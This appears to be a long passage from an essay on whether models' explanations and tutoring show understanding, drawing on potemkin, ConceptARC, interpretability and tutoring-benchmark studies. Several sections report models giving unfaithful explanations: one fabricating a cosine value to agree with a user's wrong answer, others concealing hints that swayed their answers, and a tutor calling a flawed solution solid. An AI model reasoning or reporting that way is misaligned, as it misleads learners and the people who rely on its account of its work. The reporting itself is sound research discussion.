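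Later experiments varied content and delivery separately. In 1975 Ware and Reed Williams showed each of 207 students one of six versions of a lecture, which made 26, 14 or 4 substantive points in a lively or dull manner. Students learned somewhat more from the lively versions, but their ratings of those versions varied little with the amount of content. Philip Abrami and colleagues reviewed such experiments in 1982 and concluded that expressive delivery had a large effect on ratings and a small one on learning, while content had the opposite pattern.

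Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad (2014) showed the original Dr Fox film to new groups of students. These students also rated the lecture favourably, but when Peer and Babad asked whether they had learned anything, most did not think they had. A questionnaire about whether a lecturer is interesting and well organised can therefore give a misleading result even when the students are not fooled about what they learned.

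Shana Carpenter and colleagues (2013) found that a fluent explanation can lead people to overestimate how much they have learned. In their first experiment, 42 students watched a video, about a minute long, of a woman explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently, while in the other she said the same words haltingly, hunched over her notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember about half of the explanation ten minutes later, and those who saw the halting one expected to remember about a quarter. Both groups actually remembered around a quarter.

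The speaker knew the same amount in both videos, so her fluency was no evidence of her knowledge, but it changed how much the viewers thought they had learned. These results cast doubt on the first premise, that the score reflects the teaching, more directly than on the second. Dr Fox would have scored zero if he had been graded on how much game theory his audience could use afterwards. Fluency is likely to distort scores more when chatbots do the teaching, because they write fluently about almost anything.

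### Experts who misjudge beginners

People who understand a subject well can also be poor judges of what makes it hard. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino (2003) asked 48 trainee teachers to judge how difficult pupils would find a set of algebra problems. Some problems were equations, and others put the same mathematics into words or a short story. Trainees who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they could solve story problems. Earlier research had found that pupils beginning algebra often did better on story problems, which they could solve by informal methods such as working backwards from the result.

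Nathan and Petrosino called this the expert blind spot. Someone who has used equations for years turns every story problem into an equation first, and so assumes that a beginner must do the same. The study measured trainees' judgements, not their lessons, so it doesn't show that the more advanced trainees taught badly. But a teacher who believed that story problems were harder would probably leave them until late in the course, even though they were the problems her pupils were best able to solve.

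The German study found a similar gap between knowing mathematics and knowing how to teach it. Teachers trained for the academic schools were 1.26 standard deviations ahead of those trained for other schools in mathematics, but only 0.43 ahead in pedagogical content knowledge. When Baumert and colleagues compared teachers with equal knowledge of mathematics, those trained for the less academic schools were 0.35 standard deviations ahead in pedagogical content knowledge. Testing the two groups only on explaining mathematics to weaker pupils would underrate how much mathematics the academic-school teachers understood.

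A failed lesson is weaker evidence that someone doesn't understand a subject than a failed answer to a question about it. If a tutor can't help a pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, she may not understand fractions, or she may understand them so well that she has forgotten what it was like not to understand them. An examiner can distinguish the two by describing the pupil's method to her and asking whether it would ever work. Answering requires her to know the mathematics, but not to guess what a beginner is thinking.

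### Teaching as a cause of understanding

A good lesson may also come from someone who did not understand the material until she had to teach it. Keiichi Kobayashi's 2019 meta-analysis found that people who prepared to teach something and then taught it scored about half a standard deviation higher on later tests than people who only studied it. Those who prepared but never taught scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than the people who only studied.

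An experiment by Aloysius Koh, Sze Chi Lee and Stephen Lim (2018) suggests that some of this benefit comes from recalling the material. They had 124 students study a text about sound waves and the Doppler effect, the change in pitch when a siren passes. One group taught the material without notes, another taught it from a script, a third wrote down what they could remember, and a fourth did arithmetic. A week later, students who had taught without notes understood the material better than those who had taught from the script, and about as well as those who had written down what they remembered. Students who had taught from the script did no better than those who had done arithmetic.

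The researchers concluded that teaching helps largely because the teacher has to retrieve the material from memory. The students with a script could deliver a complete lesson without recalling the material, and a week later, teaching it had made no detectable difference to their understanding. Anyone using a lesson as evidence of understanding would therefore need to know whether the teacher had notes.

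For a person, this confound affects which point in time the evidence applies to. If a candidate prepares for a week and then teaches the topic well, she may understand it now but not have understood it when she wrote her coursework. An examiner who wants to know about the coursework has to question her before she has time to prepare.

In ordinary use, teaching doesn't change a language model's parameters, so the model does not learn from a lesson in the way Koh's students did. But everything it has written in a conversation becomes part of its input for the next reply. If it explains why the first n odd numbers add up to n² and then solves the problem about cubes, it may have used an idea it would not have found without first writing the explanation. Giving it only the problem about cubes in a new conversation shows whether it can solve the problem without that help.

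## Correct explanations that do not match what the model does

Benny could give the textbook rule for placing the decimal point in a product, but he used the same rule for sums. Language models can also explain a concept correctly and then misapply it. Sometimes a model gets the right answer but explains a correct method that it didn't use. A tutor who can't apply her own explanation probably doesn't understand it, but a tutor who solves a problem with one method and teaches another may well understand both.

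### Definitions that models could not apply

When asked about the ABAB rhyme scheme, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed an ABAB verse with words that didn't rhyme and, when asked, seemed to recognise that they didn't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call such failures "potemkins", after the façades known as Potemkin villages.

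Short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

Let X be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of texts S such that any interpretation a person could have that agrees with f* on all of S also agrees with f* on all of X. A person who marks every text in a keystone correctly therefore understands the concept. A model may have interpretations that no person could have, so marking the same texts correctly does not guarantee that it understands the concept.

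Suppose that people either understand haiku, think the pattern is 5-8-5, or think any three lines will do. A 5-8-5 poem about a bus is then a keystone, because only people who understand haiku will reject it. But a model that accepts only poems about nature would reject it too, and would also reject a perfect haiku about a bus. A keystone is a test for which the second premise of the argument from teaching to understanding is true of people but may be false of models.

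Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They judged 94.2% of the models' 224 definitions correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested how well it could classify examples as genuine or not, generate an example that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

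| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers wrong | Reported range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 to 0.52 |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate. A model that guesses on every yes-or-no question gets half of them wrong, so its doubled rate is 1. A model that knew the answers to 45% of the questions and guessed the other 55% would get about 28% wrong, so the doubled rate can be read as the share of questions on which a model is guessing.

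A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, so it halves all the rates. Halving is right for the classification task, but the researchers had not doubled the rates for the other two tasks, so halving those makes the tasks look easier than they were.

Some of the failures may have little to do with understanding the concepts. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task. One such task was to write a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A model could know what Pareto optimality is and still miscount the outcomes. For the biases, the models had to say whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed biases such as catastrophising, and the correct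 answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 got about 41% of these questions wrong, but only about 9% of the classifying questions in game theory, which have definite answers.

Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't give people the same tasks, though they published examples of errors that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. The LessWrong post points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams, although its writer doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. Strevens's physics student can likewise recite the forces on a block but can't find them in a new arrangement. The researchers' claim that no human would give such a combination of answers is therefore too strong. Because people can also recite what they can't apply, a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in people, but it is no stronger as evidence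 in models.

A correct definition is very weak evidence that a model understands a concept, because models define concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. If the models understood the concept in half of the cases and always defined it correctly in those, they must have also defined it correctly in 88.4% of the others, since the average of 100% and 88.4% is 94.2%. If they sometimes failed in the cases they understood, the second figure would be higher. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/0.884, or about 1.13.

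In a simulation, Mancoridis and colleagues added questions to the keystone, so that a model had to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly to pass. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples than when a correct definition was enough.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that consistently used a slightly wrong definition would resemble the person who counts eight syllables. To see whether this was the problem, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each item it had written was an instance of the concept. They multiplied the rate of disagreement by two, as before, and called the result incoherence.

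Models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, which corresponds to an average score of 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.03. Claude was no better than chance at judging its own examples from game theory.

In a second automatic test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and then graded both their answers and versions into which they had inserted a subtle error. One question was how two people are related if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they were third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer. The models' grades were wrong, by this standard, about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that wrongly approves its own wrong answer goes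 undetected. But a grader can also miss a subtle error through carelessness. o3-mini did worse than average on this test despite being the most coherent on the other, so the two tests evidently don't measure the same thing.

### Explanations that ask for more than a definition

Definitions are the easiest explanations to memorize. A definition of a haiku appears in thousands of books, and reciting it does not explain why a particular poem is or isn't a haiku. The potemkin results are therefore strong evidence against relying on definitions, but much weaker evidence against explanations that a model has to work out.

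In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, write detailed explanations of 20 concepts from each of 14 subjects. Each model then wrote multiple-choice questions based on its explanations and answered them without seeing the explanations again. The models often answered incorrectly. Their accuracy on these questions had a correlation of 0.361 with their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an established benchmark covering the same subjects, so one score accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other.

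Low scores are hard to interpret because the model also wrote the answer key. Suppose it explains photosynthesis well, writes an ambiguous question about it, and later picks the better of two defensible answers. If its answer key lists the other one, this counts as a failure. A low score shows that something went wrong between explaining and answering, but it doesn't identify the cause.

A better test is to have a model explain something it has just had to discover. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares three models with people on both producing the new grid and stating the rule.

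OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the 480 puzzles when the grids were given as text, with a number for each colour. People, who saw the grids as pictures, solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% for people, although the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the people's rules. In one puzzle, the solver had to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least common numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This happened to give the right colour, so the answer alone would not have shown that the model had missed the intended rule.

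When the models saw pictures, the mismatch was reversed. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated it for 23.5% but produced the right grid for 5.8%, partly because the models misjudged the size of the grid. In these cases the explanation was evidence of understanding that the answer did not show, which supports the use of explanation tests. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) supports the other half of the result. It found that models can predict correctly from examples but recover the concept behind them poorly.

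### Whether newer models still misapply what they explain

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the potemkin study on newer models. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Each model produced something with a given property and later judged whether it had that property. The models agreed with themselves on 94% of the valid examples they had written and 83% of the invalid ones.

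The difference between the two studies doesn't show that models have improved since 2025. GPT-4o, one of the least coherent models in the earlier study, did almost perfectly on several of the newer tests, so the concepts and instructions must account for much of the difference. The newer study also doesn't test whether a model can apply a definition it has given.

In one of its tests, models had to give a correct answer with an explanation that left out an essential step, then judge whether the explanation was incomplete. They said it was only 46% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would. A tutor who can't recognize an incomplete explanation would be a poor judge of her own lessons. But the instructions may have caused some of the confusion. Their example of incomplete reasoning was that 11 is the prime number among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible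 by 2 or 3. That reasoning is complete, because every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3.

A self-consistent model can also be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' self-consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for medical benchmark scores. Within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it. Like Benny, a model can have the same misconception when it writes an answer and when it checks it.

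More direct evidence comes from tests in which a model has to apply what it has stated. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) set problems in a world with altered laws of physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made five attempts each, and none of the 15 attempts passed overall. Typically, the model correctly named the new law, under which a quantity decays exponentially over time, but then used a formula from ordinary physics to calculate its answer. The sample is small, and models passed some of the individual checks. Still, these were leading models in the first half of 2026, and their error closely resembles that of a pupil who states a new rule but keeps using the old one.

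*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes the correct algorithm for a problem but fails to carry it out. The model can avoid this failure by passing the algorithm to a program that executes it. This makes the answers more reliable, but correct answers are then weaker evidence of the model's own understanding.

Results on reasoning models count against the argument in *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) that the gap between explaining a procedure and executing it is built into the design of language models. The paper argues that the two are separate kinds of pattern completion and that nothing in the model connects them, which would mean the gap persists whatever developers do. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) examined whether models correctly judge that a task needs an outside tool, such as a search engine, and whether they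 then use one. For one Qwen3 model, cases of judging correctly and acting wrongly were 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse. For the version of the model that reasons before it answers, the difference was 1.96 points.

Averages can make the gap between describing a strategy and carrying it out look smaller than it is, though. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) gave small models problems about where competing firms should locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time and almost never carried one out. In one condition, GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy 25.9% of the time and carried one out just as often, and the paper concludes that the gap has closed. But its table still gives a gap of 14.8%, most likely because the table counts problems on which the model described a correct strategy and failed to carry it out. If so, the model didn't carry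 out more than half of the strategies it described correctly, and the two rates matched only because it carried out correct strategies on other problems where it hadn't described one.

In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5.5 planned and ran simulated laboratory experiments. When running the experiments, models earned 87% of the available marks on decisions they had stated in full in their plans and 62% on decisions they had not mentioned. Stating a decision was only a weak sign that a model would get it right, because models also got many unstated decisions right. In 11 cases, a model stated a decision in full but still lost the marks. In nine of these, it carried out the plan but misinterpreted or misreported the results.

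These results suggest that the gap has narrowed for familiar concepts and for models that reason before answering. It reappears when a model has to keep applying an unfamiliar rule that conflicts with a familiar one. Tutors constantly face a similar difficulty when they work out where a pupil's mistaken rule leads, because they are used to applying the correct one.

### Adding one way and teaching another

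Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Asked how it got this, it replies that it added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the calculation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and found that the model had used a different method.

They trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using millions of features. A feature is a unit that is inactive most of the time and responds to something a person can often name, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. To identify the features involved in addition, they ran the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. The trace for 36 + 59 has roughly four steps:

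1. Some features register the approximate size of each number, and others register its last digit.
2. On one path, the approximate sizes activate a feature for sums near 92.
3. On a parallel path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates one for sums ending in 5.
4. The two paths combine, and the model outputs 95.

This works because ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, a last digit of 5 means the sum is 95. The estimate only has to narrow the sum to ten candidates or fewer. The model never has to carry, because the estimate already allows for the extra ten from 6 + 9.

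The path for last digits is more general than a stored answer to one sum. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a list of academic references. The model used it when predicting 1995 as the year of the 36th volume of a journal founded in 1960, in effect adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers altered such features, the model's predictions changed as this account implies.

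The researchers trace the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and most people learned to carry at school. It learned to add by whatever internal method reduced its prediction error, which no text describes. When someone asks how it got 95, the model gives the usual explanation about carrying.

### Whether the model understands carrying

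The case against treating the explanation as evidence of understanding is that the model seems to be repeating a lesson found in thousands of textbooks. The model also presents the explanation as a report of what it did, and that report is false. If the words "carried the 1" had no connection with how the model got its answer, they are not evidence that it understood the answer.

The case for understanding starts from the fact that people can understand a method without using it. An adult may work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1, then teach a child to carry because carrying works for any pair of numbers. If the child asks how the adult did the sum and she absent-mindedly describes carrying, she has misreported her own method, but her arithmetic is still correct.

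People often give false explanations of their own choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, passers-by were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They gave plausible reasons for their choice, but nobody mentioned position, and when asked, nearly all of them denied that it had influenced them. The experiment showed that they lacked insight into how they had chosen, but it did not test how well they understood stockings.

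Understanding a solution and knowing how one reached it are separate abilities, and a teacher mainly needs the first. I think the addition trace leaves open whether Claude 3.5 Haiku understands carrying, because it shows what the model did when it answered in a single step. A model that understood carrying might still use the faster method for small sums.

To find out whether the model understands carrying, we would have to ask questions that depend on why carrying works. We could ask for 36 + 57 in base 8, where we carry at eight instead of ten. Six and seven make thirteen, which is one eight and five ones, so we write 5 and carry 1. The next column comes to nine, which is one group of eight and one left over, so the answer is 115. The model's usual feature for last digits would give 3 instead of 5. We could also show the model a pupil who always carries 1, even for 32 + 45, and ask which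 sums the pupil will get right. Or we could ask why the carry is never more than 1 when adding two numbers (the most a column can reach is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19). The model could answer all of these questions without knowing what happens inside it.

Sometimes a false account of how the model reached its answer does expose a lack of understanding. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to solve a harder problem, multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and rounding down. The user said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the 4. The trace showed that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. The cosine is about 0.755 (taking the angle in radians), so the correct answer is 3. In the addition case the model taught a valid method that it had not used, but here it presented an invented number as a step in a calculation.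 A pupil who relied on this explanation would learn something false and could not detect the error without a calculator.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Several experiments have found unfaithful explanations without looking inside the model. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When the models changed their answers to match a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations may be more faithful when a model has to state a rule for a new puzzle. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids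 matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases examined, though the models may not have used those rules to produce the grids.

A model's explanation can affect its answer if the model writes the explanation first. If Claude 3.5 Haiku writes out the carrying step before giving a sum, it may be using that step to get the answer. Suppose the correct answer is 95. An examiner can change "carry the 1" to "carry the 2" in the working and let the model continue. If it answers 105, it is relying on the written steps, and if it still answers 95, it has either ignored them or corrected the mistake. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues made similar changes to models' reasoning and found that the effect on the answer varied widely from task to task.

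### What evidence from inside a model could add

Examining a model's internals could help show whether it worked out an explanation or memorised it. Suppose researchers found features that represent a carry while Claude 3.5 Haiku explains the method. They could suppress these features and test whether the model got worse at explaining carrying, doing sums in base 8 and spotting a pupil's forgotten carry. If all three got worse, the model would be using some of the same machinery to explain the method and to apply it, as we would expect if it understood the method rather than having memorised a lesson. If only the explanation got worse, the claim in *Comprehension Without Competence* that explaining and executing are separate would look right, at least for carrying in this model.

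Nobody has yet shown this for carrying, but some researchers have looked for shared mechanisms in other tasks. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles like those in ConceptARC, 100 for each of 16 concepts, and examined how models represent them internally. The representations clustered by the operation each puzzle required, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. Puzzles about moving objects often clustered together even when their rules and appearance were quite different. This suggests that the models had formed general ideas of these operations rather than simply storing individual puzzles.

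The clusters did not follow the concepts the puzzles were meant to test, such as inside and outside. A model could therefore group puzzles by recolouring and still have no general idea of containment, although it might represent that idea in some way other than clusters. It would take an intervention like the one on carrying to show that the model uses the clusters to solve the puzzles.

The models' answers suggest that they only partly grasped the rules. The best average score was 63%, but when Mondorf and colleagues required a model to get all ten test grids for a puzzle right, the best model succeeded on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with a 63% average would get all ten right on 63% of the puzzles if it either grasped each rule fully or missed it entirely, and on only about 1% if its errors were scattered at random. The result lies between these extremes, so the models probably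 grasped some rules, applied others unreliably and made some slips.

Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features it uses belong to a second network that imitates the model, so they can misrepresent what the model does. The researchers therefore tested their conclusions by intervening in the model itself. Two-digit addition is also an unusually favourable case because they could run every possible sum, while there is no complete list of what could come up in an hour of tutoring.

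Since then, the team at Google DeepMind has turned from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to methods it can test on practical problems, as Nanda (2025) describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he gives as an influential example Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being evaluated. Researchers can study one property like this without a full account of how the model works. Whether a model's teaching and solving share mechanisms is a similarly narrow question.

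Some researchers are also developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. These could make evidence from inside models much easier to obtain, since an examiner could read a description of what a model was doing while it taught. But the translation can be fluent and wrong, just as the model's own explanation can. For 36 + 59, it might include carrying the one only because texts about addition usually include that step. An examiner would still have to check the description by changing the activity it refers to and seeing whether the answer changed as predicted.

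## Grading a model's tutoring

Researchers mostly judge a model's teaching by what it writes to a learner, because evidence from inside the model is still scarce. A high score on a tutoring test is evidence that the model understands the solution only if it scored well because it identified where the learner's reasoning failed. A reply can also score well because it was encouraging and didn't give away the answer.

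### From a pupil's message to a score

In one maths problem, Pat has 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies for a picnic of seven people. Everyone gets "the same number of each dessert", and the task is to find one person's share. A pupil added up the desserts, divided the 126 by 7 to get 18, then divided by 3 and concluded everyone gets 6 of each, which would take 42 brownies. When a tutor suggested treating each dessert separately, the pupil correctly found 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies, but objected that these numbers weren't the same. The pupil thought each person had to get as many brownies as cookies, when the wording only means that everyone gets the same share.

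This dialogue comes from a 2025 competition described by Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task*. Seven language models and a human expert each wrote the tutor's next reply. Graders then answered four questions about each reply with "yes", "to some extent" or "no":

1. Does it recognise that the pupil has made a mistake?
2. Does it show where the mistake is and what it is?
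3. Does it offer useful guidance, such as a hint, without revealing the answer?
4. Does it make clear what the pupil should do next?

Llama-3.1-405B replied that the problem doesn't require the numbers of the different desserts to match, so 6, 9 and 3 was right. This explains the pupil's misreading, but the graders answered "no" to all four questions. Another model, Mistral, got a "yes" for recognising the mistake, though its reply largely repeated the wording that had confused the pupil. The human expert wrote that the answer should be 18, without saying 18 of what, and got a "yes" for locating the mistake. Llama revealed the answer, which explains its "no" for guidance, but its other three marks are hard to defend.

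Graders judged that, of the first 2,476 replies Kochmar and colleagues released, 78% clearly recognised the mistake, 62% located it, 57% gave good guidance and 53% made the next step clear. Recognising that there was a mistake was evidently easier than locating it. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't show how well current models would do.

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate checklist for each of 1,490 conversations about science, mathematics and computing. In one, a student misunderstands how temperature affects the colour of an arctic fox's winter fur. The checklist requires the tutor to correct the misconception and lead the student towards other factors, such as day length and hormones.

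A critical criterion is worth 5 points and a minor one 1 point. Some criteria describe things a tutor shouldn't do, such as revealing the answer when asked for a hint, and these cost 5 points. The score for a reply is

(total points for the criteria it meets) / (total of the positive points available).

Suppose the fox checklist gave 5 points for correcting the misconception, 5 for pointing to other factors and 1 for an encouraging tone, and took off 5 for revealing the answer. A reply that was only encouraging would score 1/11, or 9%, while one that met every positive criterion but revealed the answer would score 6/11, or 55%. The weights therefore determine how much an encouraging tone can make up for failing to address the misconception.

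No model scored above 56% in the original study, partly because Srinivasa and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%. Muse Spark now leads the online leaderboard, Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, with 68.55%. GPT-5.4 Pro is second with 56.62%, about one point above Gemini 2.5 Pro's winning score of 55.65% in 2025.

A test that grades a single reply can also penalise good tutoring. OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT meant for learning, scored 46.94%, while GPT-5 without it scored 55.33%. Study mode often gave part of an explanation and then asked the student a question, so it hadn't yet covered everything on the checklist. A tutor who asked a pupil how they got 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 before explaining anything would lose marks for the same reason. But study mode deserved to lose some of the marks, as when it once told a student that a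 flawed solution was solid.

### How far graders agree

Kochmar and colleagues had four people grade the replies in 200 dialogues, and their agreement averaged 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Six competition organisers later graded a smaller set with an agreement of 0.64. Both figures are fairly good for such judgements.

More than 50 teams then tried to build automatic graders to reproduce the human labels. The competition scored them by macro F1, which gives the three possible answers equal weight, however rare they are. Always answering "yes" to whether a reply recognised the mistake would have been right 74% of the time, but would have had a macro F1 of only 28 out of 100. The best graders reached 72 for recognising the mistake, 71 for the next step, 60 for locating the mistake and 58 for guidance. Whether a tutor has located the mistake is one of the questions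 that reveal most about its understanding, but it is also one of the hardest to grade automatically, because the grader has to find the mistake too.

TutorBench uses Claude Sonnet 4 as its grader. Srinivasa and colleagues had three experts mark each of 2,475 criteria as met or not met. The experts agreed with one another at a rate of 0.75, and Claude agreed with them at a rate of 0.78. Claude is therefore about as reliable as a typical expert, but neither is very reliable. If replies meet about half the criteria, two people marking at random would agree half the time, so 0.75 is halfway between chance and complete agreement.

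Graders may also respond to style. In another part of the competition, the best program identified almost perfectly which of nine tutors had written a reply (a macro F1 of 97), partly by comparing replies within the same dialogue. A grader who likes a certain style could therefore consistently favour one model without noticing.

### Whether better solvers are better tutors

If good tutoring depends on understanding the solution, we might expect models that solve more problems to tutor better. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight models on seven tasks. The table gives results for solving school maths problems, locating the first wrong step in a pupil's solution, and replying to a pupil. A small model trained as a grader compared each reply with a human teacher's, and the last two columns show how often it rated the tested model's reply higher. The detailed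 instructions listed things a good tutor does, such as asking guiding questions.

| Model | Solving | Locating the mistake | Reply preferred, simple instructions | Reply preferred, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
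| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| ScienceTutor | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| SocraticLM | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Macina and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between expertise and teaching ability. The best evidence is SocraticLM, a version of Qwen2.5-Math trained further as a tutor. The training raised the score for its replies from 0.06 to 0.39 but lowered its solving score from 0.88 to 0.73. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though, because LearnLM, a Google model specialised for teaching, was the best solver and tied for the best replies under simple instructions.

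Across all eight models, the correlation between solving and reply quality under simple instructions is −0.06, or 0.33 without Qwen2.5-Math. The correlation between solving and locating the mistake is 0.72. These figures are not very reliable with only eight models, but they fit the idea that finding a mistake requires understanding the solution, while the reply score mostly measures something else.

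The grader's training supports this. Macina and colleagues trained it to rate questions and hints above replies that contained parts of the solution. Qwen2.5-Math is optimised for mathematical reasoning, and a model that habitually writes out full solutions will score below human teachers on this measure, however well it understands those solutions. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.50 to 0.82 when it received the detailed instructions, though the instructions can't have taught it any mathematics.

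Newer models respond to instructions in the same way. *TutorMoments* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses transcripts of real tutoring sessions with American schoolchildren. Teachers marked moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and pushing the pupil to reason. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each took over from the tutor for five turns while another model played the pupil.

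Models told only to tutor well tended to help too much. All seven models scored higher when their instructions explained when to help and when to hold back. The human tutors had pushed pupils to reason in only 18% of the moments that called for it, but the teachers had looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so this doesn't show that the models tutor better than people.

Training on examples of teaching can also raise scores. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models did well on teaching tasks with checkable solutions but struggled to apply teaching principles. Models improved substantially after training on material written to demonstrate those principles. This could mean that the models learned to diagnose pupils better, or only that they learned to sound like good tutors.

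The public leaderboard for *MathTutorBench: A Benchmark for Measuring Open-ended Pedagogical Capabilities of LLM Tutors* still lists only the original eight models, but the TutorBench leaderboard gives some evidence about newer ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 52.99%, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the gap is larger than the stated margins of error, so getting better at solving problems evidently doesn't guarantee a better score on this test. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 49.00% when it reasons before replying and 45.70% when it doesn't, and the other Claude models listed in both forms also do better with reasoning. The difference is very small for Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 53.68% with reasoning and 53.55% without.

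### What a weak correlation would mean

A weak correlation between solving and tutoring scores might mean that tutoring is the better measure of understanding, because stored answers can raise a solving score but help much less when a pupil makes an unusual mistake. But the correlation would be just as weak if graders mostly rewarded patience and guiding questions, which a model can learn without understanding any particular solution.

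Testing models on new problems could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose several models can all add up the first n odd numbers, and we ask them to add up 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on. If tutoring scores measure deeper understanding, they should be better than the original solving scores at predicting which models succeed, but worse if they measure manner. None of these benchmarks includes such a comparison, but the large effect of instructions suggests that manner accounts for much of the guidance scores, at least.

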